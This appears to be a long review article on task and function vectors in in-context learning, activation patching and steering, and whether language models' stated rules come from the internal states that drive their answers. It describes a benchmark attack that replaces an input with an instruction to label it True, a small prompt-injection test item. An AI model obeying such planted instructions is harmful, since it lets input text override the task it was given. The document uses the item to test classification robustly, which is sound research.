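# Task and function vectors in in-context learning, and whether a model's stated rule reads them

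## What it would mean for a stated rule to read an internal task representation

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A capable model given the text "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" will very likely continue with "slow", even though nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Each input-output pair is called a demonstration, and here two are enough for the model to apply the pattern to a new word.

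Suppose someone then asks the model to state the rule, and it correctly replies that the second word is the opposite of the first. Models sometimes apply a rule well but state it badly, a shortfall known as the articulation gap, and even a correct statement could come from something other than whatever produced "slow" inside the model. Researchers can test this because they can extract part of what a model has picked up from the demonstrations as a single vector and use that vector to trigger the task in another prompt.

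### From tokens to an answer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines step by step. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

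Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position, the residual stream, as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

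where m_ℓ is the output of a block that works on one position at a time, and a_ℓj is the output of the layer's j-th attention head. Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A head at the colon after "fast" can copy something from the residual stream at "cold" or "short". It can reach backwards only, never to later text. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

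When the model writes out its rule, its attention heads can access the demonstrations, the model's own answer "slow", and the activations at all of those positions, including whatever state at the colon after "fast" led to the answer. A reader can't tell from the finished sentence about opposites which of these the heads used.

### Patching and steering

Researchers learn what an activation does by replacing it and observing how the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The method detects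 only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses any part of the model that handles "this is a sentence about a location", which both prompts need.

The same procedure works for tasks. An experimenter can take the activation at the final colon of the antonym prompt and patch it into a run on "fast:" alone, where nothing in the prompt particularly favors "slow". If the model then outputs "slow", the activation was sufficient to produce the task in that setting. A patch in the other direction, from a run without a coherent task into the antonym run, tests whether the activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the task alone, restoring one is enough and breaking one changes nothing. Some models also have backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. An unchanged output is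 therefore weak evidence that the patched component plays no role.

Steering adds a vector v to an activation h instead of replacing it, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Todd and colleagues averaged the last-token activations from many antonym prompts. They then added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, while it processed single words without demonstrations. GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. A function vector, which they built from the outputs of selected attention heads, worked considerably better.

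### Three routes to a stated rule

The description "the second word is the opposite of the first" could come about in at least three ways.

- **Direct reading.** The state that made the model answer "slow" also feeds the description. Attention heads at the positions where the model writes its description copy from that state, and later layers turn it into words such as "opposite".
- **Fresh derivation.** The demonstrations are still in the prompt. The model works out a rule from "hot: cold, tall: short" as it would from any list of pairs, whether or not it had ever answered "fast:".
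- **Inference from answers.** The model's heads pick up its own reply "slow" next to "fast", perhaps along with many earlier replies, and the model describes the pattern as an outside observer would.

In ordinary use, all three routes lead the model to state the rule as "opposites". Changing the demonstrations does not distinguish them either. If translation pairs replace the antonyms, the answers and the stated rule both change on every route, because the prompt causes both. Distinguishing the routes requires an experiment that changes the internal state while keeping the prompt fixed.

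*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports such an experiment for answers. Every demonstration in the model's prompt turned a present-tense verb into the past tense, but the vector patched into the model came from demonstrations that turned verbs into the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form with 95% accuracy.

In the running example, this would mean leaving the antonym pairs in the prompt and inserting the task state for English-to-Spanish translation. If the model then completes "fast:" with "rápido", the three routes predict different descriptions of the rule, depending on what the text contains when the model is asked for it.

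| Route | State swapped, no answer in the text yet | State swapped, "rápido" in the text | State untouched, experimenter types in "rápido" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Translation | Translation | Opposites |
| Fresh derivation | Opposites | Opposites | Opposites |
| Inference from answers | Nothing to go on | Translation | Translation |

These predictions are idealised, since a real model could mix the routes, or treat "rápido" as one more demonstration and hedge. The middle column can mislead an experimenter because direct reading and inference from answers predict the same result there. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) formally requires that the two be separated. This requirement, called "internality", is that the state's influence on the description must not pass through text the model has already produced. One way to meet it is to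 ask for the behaviour and the description in separate conversations, as Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau do in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). Another is to keep the input text identical and score only the first token of the report, as Zou, Sun and colleagues do in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026).

Even with the text controlled, the result needs careful interpretation. If the experimenter swaps the task state at one position but the description draws on a copy elsewhere, the model will still output "opposites" even though it does read a task state. A very broad alteration may change the description even if the model doesn't read a task state, because it may disturb the machinery the model would use to derive the rule afresh.

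A changed description can also mislead because an intervention may cause a correct report without acting through the state that the report is about, as Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For example, a vector that makes a model translate into Spanish might also raise the score of the word "Spanish" wherever a language name would fit. The model would then say "Spanish" when asked for the rule, but it would say it just as readily in a sentence about holidays. Lindsey gives a similar example in which a model is steered towards the word "love" and asked what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the steering made "love" a more likely word to complete a stock sentence.

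Some evidence suggests that a model's reports can depend on internal states not visible in the text. Zou and colleagues added a concept vector at one of ten token positions, left the text unchanged, and asked the model which position they had altered. Three open models named the right position in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Lindsey inserted the unprompted word "bread" into a conversation as if Claude Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked about it, and the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so inference from answers cannot explain the difference, though the injection might only have made "bread" fit the context better. Both experiments tested single concepts that researchers inserted, and a rule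 that the model formed from demonstrations could behave differently.

### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A report is accurate if it matches the model's behaviour, whatever caused the report. It is grounded if the internal state that causes the behaviour also causes the report. By Lindsey's test, if the state had been different, the description would have changed to match. A model that says it is a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training, so that its report doesn't depend on its architecture when it answers.

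A less obvious example is fresh derivation, where the model works out its stated rule from the demonstrations in the prompt. The model answers "slow", "small", "empty" to the right prompts and says that its rule is to give opposites. No behavioural test on those prompts will find a fault. If the translation state is then swapped in and the demonstrations are left unchanged, the model answers with Spanish words but still describes its rule as "opposites". The original report was accurate only because the state and the prompt happened to agree. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a "correct confabulator".

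A description can also be grounded but wrong, as it would be if it depended on the antonym state but came out as "words for extremes".

A report must share more than a distant cause with the answer to count as grounded. Even when the model derives the rule afresh, the answer and the report both depend on the activations at "hot" and "cold", so if any shared cause were enough, nearly every statement about a prompt would be grounded. Atkinson and colleagues look for a shared *proximal* cause, which in the running example would be the state the model forms once it has combined the demonstrations into a task. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, ask for a relevant causal connection between the internal state and the content of the report.

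Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that monitors the first. They point out that a model also reads its own hidden states when it labels a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. The claim that a stated rule uses the task state is weaker. It would be enough to show that this state is a proximal cause of both the stated rule and the model's answers on the task.

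Their experiments do show how easily something like fresh derivation can be mistaken for self-knowledge. In earlier studies, models had learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations, which looked like a form of self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input text alone, and these did as well as the models. When they rearranged the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, the models' performance fell closer to chance. They also cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who reported in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour by causes that had nothing to do with it.

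Morris and Plunkett argue that grounded reports are more likely to stay accurate in situations unlike those in training, where a model's stored knowledge about itself may no longer hold. Nothing is at stake with the antonym prompt, but the same reasoning applies when a model describes how it makes decisions.

### Present, decodable, used in speech

In work on this question, three claims about a task such as "give the opposite" are easy to confuse. The information may be *present* in the activations, meaning that they differ systematically between antonym prompts and others. It may be *decodable*, meaning that some outside method can recover it. And the model may *use* it to describe the task, meaning that the computation that produces the description depends on it. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines think about representation, describes a similar progression from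 mere information to potential use to actual use, and warns that a decodable state may have no causal effect.

To read a model's internal representations from outside, researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect three things about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world. Across four open models, the probes got all three right on 92.5 to 94.8% of 920 test requests. The same models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the probes learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 labelled requests and the models saw four examples. Even so, the probes' success did not show that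 the models could state the same information.

Information that a probe can decode may not affect behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* reports on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count with high accuracy from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In middle layers, patching changed the answer where probes could decode little.

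*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found a comparable mismatch in language models. It uses "function vector" to mean an average difference between activations with and without demonstrations. The decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation to produce a ranking of words. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens did not find the correct answer at any layer. In only 3 did the lens find the answer when steering failed. A small neural network, which is a more flexible decoder, recovered the answer in 5 of the 10, so the lens had missed information that was present in those cases. Nadaf used the lens to look for the answer ("slow" in the running example) in activations without steering, so these results don't show whether it could find the *name* of the rule.

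A task state shown to affect a model's answers may not affect its description of the rule, because the two outputs come at different positions in the text and different heads may produce them. Patching the state while the model describes its rule tests the link, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that such an intervention shows that a component is causally relevant but leaves its role open. For example, a patch that merely confuses the model will also change its description. A more informative test would keep the same antonym demonstrations, insert task states for translation, plurals and past tense in turn, and check whether each description names the task the model is then performing.

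## ArticulateRules: models that classify by a rule they cannot state

How a model arrives at the rule it states matters most if it can apply a rule without being able to state it. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) were the first to measure this articulation gap systematically, in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* Their dataset, ArticulateRules, consists of simple rules for sorting short strings of words into two classes. They test whether a model that sorts the strings correctly can also state the rule. They call an explanation "faithful" if it describes the model's behaviour over a wide range of inputs. Such an explanation is accurate but not necessarily grounded.

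### Rules, texts and attacks

The dataset has 29 rule templates, such as "contains the word W", "repeats the word W" and "words are in alphabetical order". A program fills in a template's blanks to make a rule, generates strings of five lower-case words or digits, and labels each string True or False. The words come from a list of 100 common French words and from the 1,000 most common English words, leaving out function words such as "the".

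Random strings are not enough to determine many of the rules. For example, if every True string contains "dog" in lower case, the examples don't show whether "DOG" would count. Sherburn and colleagues therefore added 15 kinds of adversarial attack, edits that take a string outside the usual distribution. Some replace the key word with a synonym, a translation or a common misspelling. Others put a space inside the word, add formatting marks, or replace the whole string with an instruction to label it True. The attacks help determine the rule and test whether a model still follows it on a kind of string it has not seen.

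In the in-context version, each prompt had 64 labelled strings, half of them attacked, and the out-of-distribution test used a kind of attack missing from those examples. The fine-tuning version trained the model on many prompts, each with 32 unattacked examples.

In both versions, a model's statements were little evidence of the rule it used unless it classified well. For the in-context test, the researchers chose the three templates on which each model classified ordinary strings best, and every model averaged above 90% on them. They then measured accuracy on attacked strings. For the fine-tuned model, they kept ten templates and required over 90% accuracy on both ordinary and attacked strings.

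### One rule from examples to grade

One of the in-context prompts uses the rule "the input contains the word 'card'". It opens by telling the model that the labels follow a very simple pattern, explainable in plain English. These are four of its examples:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| stick iron card differ foot | True |
| cardinal unit many allow stand | False |
| simple famous carte run truck | False |
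| The input contains the word "card". | False |

The model then has to label "felt card continent", which is shorter than any ordinary string. The correct label is True.

The prompt for the articulation test gives labelled examples of the same kind and asks for the most likely pattern behind them. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks between two rules, only one of which fits the examples, so guessing scores 50%. In the free-form version, the model writes the rule itself, and a person or GPT-4 compares it with the intended rule. A reply that "card" is one of the words in the input should pass, but a reply that some word begins with "card" should fail because the "cardinal" string is labelled False. On 78 statements that people had already graded, GPT-4 gave the same grade about 95% of the time.

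In one failure on this template, the intended rule was that the input contains "broke", but a fine-tuned GPT-3 replied that "broke" was in position 4 and not capitalised.

The last row of the table is odd, since most readers would say that the sentence contains the word "card". The program presumably matches the word only between spaces, and here the word has quotation marks and a full stop attached. So even the official English rule only closely approximates the labels.

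### The intended rule and the rule the model follows

A model can classify every test string correctly without using the intended rule. Sherburn and colleagues describe a model whose real rule is "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never appears in a test. A more worrying problem for the scores is that a model might learn a different rule that fits its examples and describe it correctly, but a grader who had only the intended rule would mark the description wrong.

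The researchers would accept any statement that described the model's own classifications across a wide range of ordinary and attacked strings, even if it wasn't the rule they intended. They read 200 of the 480 in-context statements and hundreds from the fine-tuned models, looking for alternative rules that fit, and found none. Every statement they read either matched the intended rule or contradicted the examples in the prompt.

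This makes it unlikely that strict grading produced the low scores. The check is not quite complete, because a statement that contradicts the examples could still describe a model's mistakes. A model that followed the intended rule on over 90% of attacked strings made few such mistakes, but the smaller models, which followed it on 72 to 82%, made more.

### In-context results

Each figure is an average over the model's own three best templates, in percent.

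| Model | Ordinary strings | Attacked strings | Multiple choice | Free-form statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.8 | 82.2 | 51.0 | 0 |
| Babbage | 91.7 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 0 |
| Curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |

Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3. Their failures are hard to interpret because their results on attacked strings suggest they were only loosely following the intended rules.

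GPT-3 shows the clearest gap between classifying by a rule and stating it. It classified nearly all ordinary strings and about 90% of attacked ones correctly, but stated the rule correctly only about 7% of the time. Poor phrasing can't fully explain this, because GPT-3 also did no better than chance when it only had to choose between two written rules. GPT-4 always chose correctly but failed to write an acceptable rule in 28% of cases.

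The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is hard to interpret because the models may have been tested on different templates, and only GPT-4 had been trained to follow instructions. Sherburn and colleagues think this training accounts for part of the difference, but doubt that it explains all of it, given how badly GPT-3 did even after they fine-tuned it.

### Fine-tuned GPT-3

Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 exceeded 90% accuracy on ordinary strings for only 5 of the 29 templates in this version of the test. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help much. Fine-tuning on 300 classification prompts raised the number of templates to 20. After a second round of fine-tuning, on 500 prompts with attacked strings, the model classified both kinds of string with over 90% accuracy on all ten selected templates.

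That model still depended somewhat on having been trained on the attacks. The researchers left one kind of attack out of the second round and then tested the model on it. Accuracy stayed above 90% for all ten templates when the missing attack was the false instruction, for six when it inserted spaces, and for only three when it added formatting marks.

The fine-tuned model failed to state its rule correctly in any of 200 attempts. On multiple choice, it beat chance for six of the ten templates. For "does not start with the word W", it picked the correct option only 8% of the time. This is far worse than guessing and suggests that something other than the rule influenced its choice. Sherburn and colleagues mention one possibility, that a model may prefer whichever option looks most like the inputs.

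They then trained the model on correct explanations for nine of the ten templates and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each template. Free-form accuracy reached 40% for one template, 15% for another and 5% for a third, but stayed at zero for the other seven. The wrong answers often included the right word but misstated how the rule used it. For example, when the rule was that the input does not contain "suffix", the model wrote that the input contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s".

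In an appendix, Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a reason why fine-tuning might improve classification without improving articulation. Training may only have added a linear classifier on top of the final activations, which uses a weighted sum of their values to decide between True and False. The model would have no way to put such a classifier into words.

If this idea is right, the activations must already have carried most of the answer. The key word changes from prompt to prompt, so a fixed weighted sum could only work if earlier layers had computed whether the new string fits the examples. The added classifier would then resemble a probe built into the model, and the information it decoded would determine the label without reaching the description. But the idea cannot explain the in-context results, because GPT-3 showed a large gap there with its weights unchanged.

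Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe what they have learned. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated information that was only implicit in their fine-tuning data, without first reasoning step by step. The set-up was different, since the information was spread across training examples rather than given in a prompt. Models fine-tuned to have a preference also sometimes act on it before they can report it. Still, the fine-tuned GPT-3's score of zero seems to reflect that model and its training more than fine-tuning in general.

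### The gap in later models

Sherburn and colleagues finished most of their experiments by June 2023, so their scores are dated. Later researchers have mostly used harder rules, including the logical ones that *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) gave to GPT-4. The scores from this later work can show whether the gap persists when the rule is difficult enough, but lower scores on harder rules should not be read as a decline from GPT-4's 72%.

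In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning, in which a model states the pattern before it answers, across 16 models and nine sets of pattern tasks. Direct answers were more accurate by 5.1 percentage points on average. On one set, MiniSCAN, models translate made-up words into symbols. Separate tests showed that they could both infer the pattern and apply it in only 5.3% of cases, yet they answered correctly 16.7% of the time when they reasoned first, so many correct answers must have followed a wrong stated pattern. The researchers conclude that models do some of the work implicitly, alongside the written reasoning. Extra text before the answer also does harm by itself, since accuracy generally fell even when the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets first.

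Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) moved the question into a text adventure called Hero's Journey, released in June 2026. The player reads accounts of earlier quests and must work out, for example, which weapon defeats a guardian of a given class and role. There are eight kinds of task, and each has enough information in the accounts to determine the rule. The researchers score success by how quickly it comes. If trying every option would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, the efficiency is

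(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With four possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 1/3, and on the last 0. The researchers multiply the efficiency of successful runs by the success rate. They also ask the player to describe the rule, and a language model grades the description as wrong, partly right or right. Its grades agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

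Across 48 pairs of model and task, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54. For humans it was 0.85. People who missed the rule generally played inefficiently, while several models played reasonably well with a description score at or near zero. Some of the scores show how far the two can diverge, in both directions (all on a scale from 0 to 1):

| Task | Player | Efficiency score | Description score |
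|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets the weapon's size, role sets its colour | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| | Humans | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Class sets the size, except for one special role | Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| | Humans | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Class sets an extra action, role sets when to do it | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| | Humans | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The human benchmark of 0.85 is rough because it comes from only seven people, who each tried a subset of the tasks. Also, an efficient but inarticulate model isn't necessarily using a rule it can't state, since it may be succeeding by copying and have no rule to state. On one task, models did best when the accounts were incomplete, which is when copying a weapon seen earlier was most likely to work.

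*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026) describes in more detail what goes wrong in the statements. Each input has seven or eight attributes, each of which is low, medium or high. A hidden concept decides the label, for instance that attribute 2 must be high and attribute 5 must not be low. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the researchers checked that only one concept fitted them, so ambiguity could not explain a wrong answer.

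Four open models labelled new inputs with 67 to 83% accuracy. When the labels instead followed the concept the model had stated, accuracy was 50 to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. No model named exactly the right set of attributes, and the models typically listed almost every attribute in the input. Labels based on the stated concept were wrong for 32 to 39% of the inputs that the same model had labelled correctly by answering directly. Supplying the true concept raised accuracy substantially, so applying a written rule was not the main difficulty.

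Liu and colleagues also tried to close the gap by training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which never stated a concept correctly before training. Training it only to state concepts raised its accuracy on that task to 96%, but its accuracy on direct answers fell from 64% to chance. This reverses the articulation gap, although the model may only have stopped answering in the required form. Training on both tasks together gave 97% for statements and 98% for direct answers, and both skills carried over to types of concept not seen in training.

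The four larger models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two proprietary models in Hero's Journey were lightweight versions. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it sixty labelled points on a plane and asked it to label more points and explain the rule it was using. They then drew the boundary that the explanation implied. The labels and the explanation both fitted the true pattern in 6 of 20 tasks. Only the labels fitted in 4 tasks, and neither fitted in the other 10.

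This comparison is looser than the previous one. The researchers judged the fit by eye, and they judged labels and explanations against the true pattern. In the ten double failures, the explanation could in principle have matched the model's own wrong labels. In the same experiments, the model's labels agreed about 91% of the time with a method that copies the label of the nearest known point. If the model works roughly that way, "points inside the circle are True" may describe the data well without describing how the model labelled them, and there might be no short rule for it to report.

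A model's explanations of itself can still help predict its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how well other models could predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These were not explanations of rules learned from demonstrations, so the result doesn't contradict the gap between following such a rule and stating it.

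### What behaviour leaves open

ArticulateRules nearly excludes one of the three routes by design, the one in which the model infers the rule from its own answers. The prompt that asks for the rule contains labels supplied by the researchers and none of the model's own answers. The same is true when Liu and colleagues ask for a concept. In the tabular experiment, by contrast, the model gave its labels and its explanation together, so the explanation could have drawn on the labels.

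GPT-4 may have read the rule from the internal state it used to classify, or it may have worked the rule out afresh, since it could have found the word "card" just by looking through the 64 labelled strings. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish introspection from a likely continuation of the text.

Failures are not much more informative. When a stated concept reverses a third of a model's correct answers, the description clearly lacks something that the answers depend on. The model may have derived the concept afresh and done it badly, or it may have read its task state and misreported it. The success of joint training is also ambiguous, since the training could have connected the description to the existing state or taught the model a separate skill of working out concepts from a hundred examples.

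A perfect score is consistent with either route, so better models will not settle the question. Sherburn and colleagues propose looking inside the model to see whether classification and articulation rely on the same components. Shared components would show that a statement is grounded only if they were a proximal cause of both outputs. It would not be enough for the two tasks to share the components that read the examples.

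## How a demonstrated task is extracted as a vector and moved to another prompt

To test whether a model's answers and its stated rule share a component, researchers must first find one that carries the task when the model answers. Two groups independently found candidates in 2023. Hendel and colleagues saved a whole activation from the end of a prompt with demonstrations and called it a task vector. Todd and colleagues traced the task to a small set of attention heads and summed their outputs to make a function vector.

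### A learning step and an applying step

Hendel and colleagues borrowed an idea from statistical learning theory. A learning algorithm looks at training examples and picks one function from a family, usually by setting some parameters. In the simplest case the family is h(x; θ) = θ · x, and learning means choosing θ. They asked whether in-context learning has the same structure. If T is the model, S the demonstrations and x the new input, or query, their hypothesis is

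T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

Here θ(S) is a vector the model computes from the demonstrations alone, and f is the computation the rest of the model performs on that vector and the query.

A transformer doesn't have to work like this. Its heads can reach both the demonstrations and the query in every layer, so it could compare "fast" with "hot" and "tall" directly and never form a separate representation of the task. To test the hypothesis, the researchers had to keep the query out of θ and the demonstrations out of f. Applied to the antonym example, their procedure runs as follows:

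1. Write the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, plum →", where "plum" is a dummy query that has nothing to do with the word of interest.
2. Run the model and save the activation at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ(S). It can't contain anything about "fast", which the model has not seen.
3. Run the model on "fast →" alone, and at layer L overwrite the activation at the arrow with θ(S).
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model outputs "slow".

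The researchers also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but this worked poorly. Because a dummy query could itself affect the vector, they made 50 vectors for each task with different demonstrations and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

They chose L by testing different layers on a separate set of queries. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, at a similar depth in LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers. A peak in the middle makes sense if the model needs some layers to combine the demonstrations and later ones to apply the result to "fast".

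Across 18 tasks and seven open models, the patched model kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with demonstrations in the prompt. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B, in percent:

| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Query with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 19 | 74 | 80 |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 100 | 98 |
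| Country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| English to Spanish | 5 | 78 | 82 |
| French to English | 25 | 54 | 72 |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5 | 34 | 50 |

The antonym row slightly overstates the vector's effect, since the model already gave an opposite 19% of the time when it saw only a word and an arrow. The past-tense row has almost none of this problem. Every answer in the study was a single token, which limits how complicated the tasks could be.

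Patching the vector into a bare query shows that it is sufficient when nothing else in the prompt indicates a task. In an ordinary run, though, the layers after L can still attend to the demonstrations, so Hendel and colleagues also tested three pairs of conflicting tasks. The vector for "-ing" forms overrode demonstrations of the past tense. With demonstrations of "next letter", the vector for "convert to upper case" produced capitals 77% of the time. With demonstrations that picked the last item of a list, the vector for picking the first item led the model to pick the first item 78% of the time.

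They concluded that the model mainly relies on θ and largely disregards the demonstrations by that stage. They tested only three pairs of tasks, and a full overwrite could hide a weaker direct route from the demonstrations that normally contributes to the answer. But the result does rule out later layers simply working out the task again from the visible examples, because the model would then have followed the demonstrations instead of θ.

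### Finding the heads that carry the task

A task vector contains everything the model represents at one position, including traces of the dummy query and the prompt's format. Todd and colleagues wanted something narrower, so they looked only at attention heads, because information from "cold" and "short" can reach the final colon only through them.

Their method compares normal prompts with shuffled-label prompts such as "hot: short, tall: cold, fast:". The words and the layout are the same, but the pairs no longer follow a rule. For each head j in layer ℓ, the researchers first averaged its output at the last token over a set P_t of normal prompts for task t, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly:

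ā_ℓj(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ a_ℓj(p), summed over the prompts p in P_t

They then ran the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, replaced that one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer y went up. They call this the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE(a_ℓj | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_ℓj := ā_ℓj(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-J gives "slow" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled pairs, and 0.16 when one head's output is replaced with its average over antonym prompts. That head's effect on the prompt is the difference, 0.06. A head that only tracks punctuation should score about zero, because shuffling the pairs doesn't change the punctuation.

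Averaging the effect over shuffled prompts, and then over tasks, gives each head a single score. The researchers kept the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and the top 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, these heads sit mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the outputs in the demonstrations ("cold" and "short" rather than "hot" and "tall"). If A is the selected set, the function vector is the sum of their averages:

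v_t = Σ ā_ℓj(t), summed over the heads in A

The researchers use the same heads for every task, so the antonym and translation vectors differ only in what those heads output. Patching is not the only way to select heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks them by how far their output on task prompts departs from what is expected from ordinary text, and also treats these departures as function vectors.

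### Moving the vector into other text

Todd and colleagues added each function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. They tested six tasks in the most detail: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals.

| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Shuffled labels | 39.1 | 90.8 |
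| GPT-J | Query alone | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled labels | 52.3 | 96.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Query alone | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures count only queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The shuffled-label scores start high because a model can guess some tasks even from wrong pairs. Queries without demonstrations are the harder test. On these, GPT-J reached only 9.5% when the researchers added the average of the whole activation instead of the function vector. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% with the function vector, and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%.

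For antonyms alone, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy to 48.2%, about twice the accuracy with the averaged activation. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. The researchers gave GPT-J the beginning of a sentence containing a word, added the antonym vector at the last token and at every token it then generated, and checked whether the correct antonym appeared within five tokens. For the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the correct antonym appeared 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

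One of these sentences contradicts the task. It reads "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", and the model steered by the vector completed it with an antonym 52.7% of the time. Such a completion would read, for example, "The word slow can be understood as a synonym for fast". The experimenters wrote the synonym wording, so this was not a failure of self-report, but it shows that a model can carry out a task in the middle of a sentence that misdescribes it.

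The demonstrations for the English-to-French vector paired only single words, but the steered model sometimes translated the requested word and then continued the sentence in French. A description such as "translate each word into French" would fit the demonstrations but understate what the vector makes the model do.

### Why the antonym vector cannot be a simple shift

Some relations between words correspond roughly to a fixed shift in a model's vector space. Adding the same vector to "France" and "Japan", for example, may give results near "Paris" and "Tokyo". Function vectors would be much less interesting if they worked this way, since each would only be a shift from inputs to outputs.

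Todd and colleagues point out that antonyms rule this out. Suppose that one shift v turned every word into its opposite. Then

fast + v = slow and slow + v = fast

Substituting the first equation into the second gives fast + 2v = fast, so v = 0 and "fast" would equal "slow". No constant shift can do the task in both directions. Yet adding the antonym vector does make the model output the right word in both directions, so later layers must combine the vector and the query nonlinearly.

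The vector's effect at different depths supports this. Adding it works in early and middle layers but has almost no effect in the last ones. If the vector simply shifted the output towards the answer, it should still work there, since the residual stream would carry the shift straight to the output. The vector seems to depend on later layers that can find the opposite of a word once it has set them to that task.

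### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a function vector has parts, it should be possible to recombine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to copy the last (France), and a third is to name the capital of the first (Rome). The researchers built a vector for the capital of the last item (Paris) out of the other three:

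v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

Subtracting the vector for copying the first item should remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent, this time on all queries.

| Task on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Give the capitalised first letter | 75 | 76 | 95 |
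| Put into the past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
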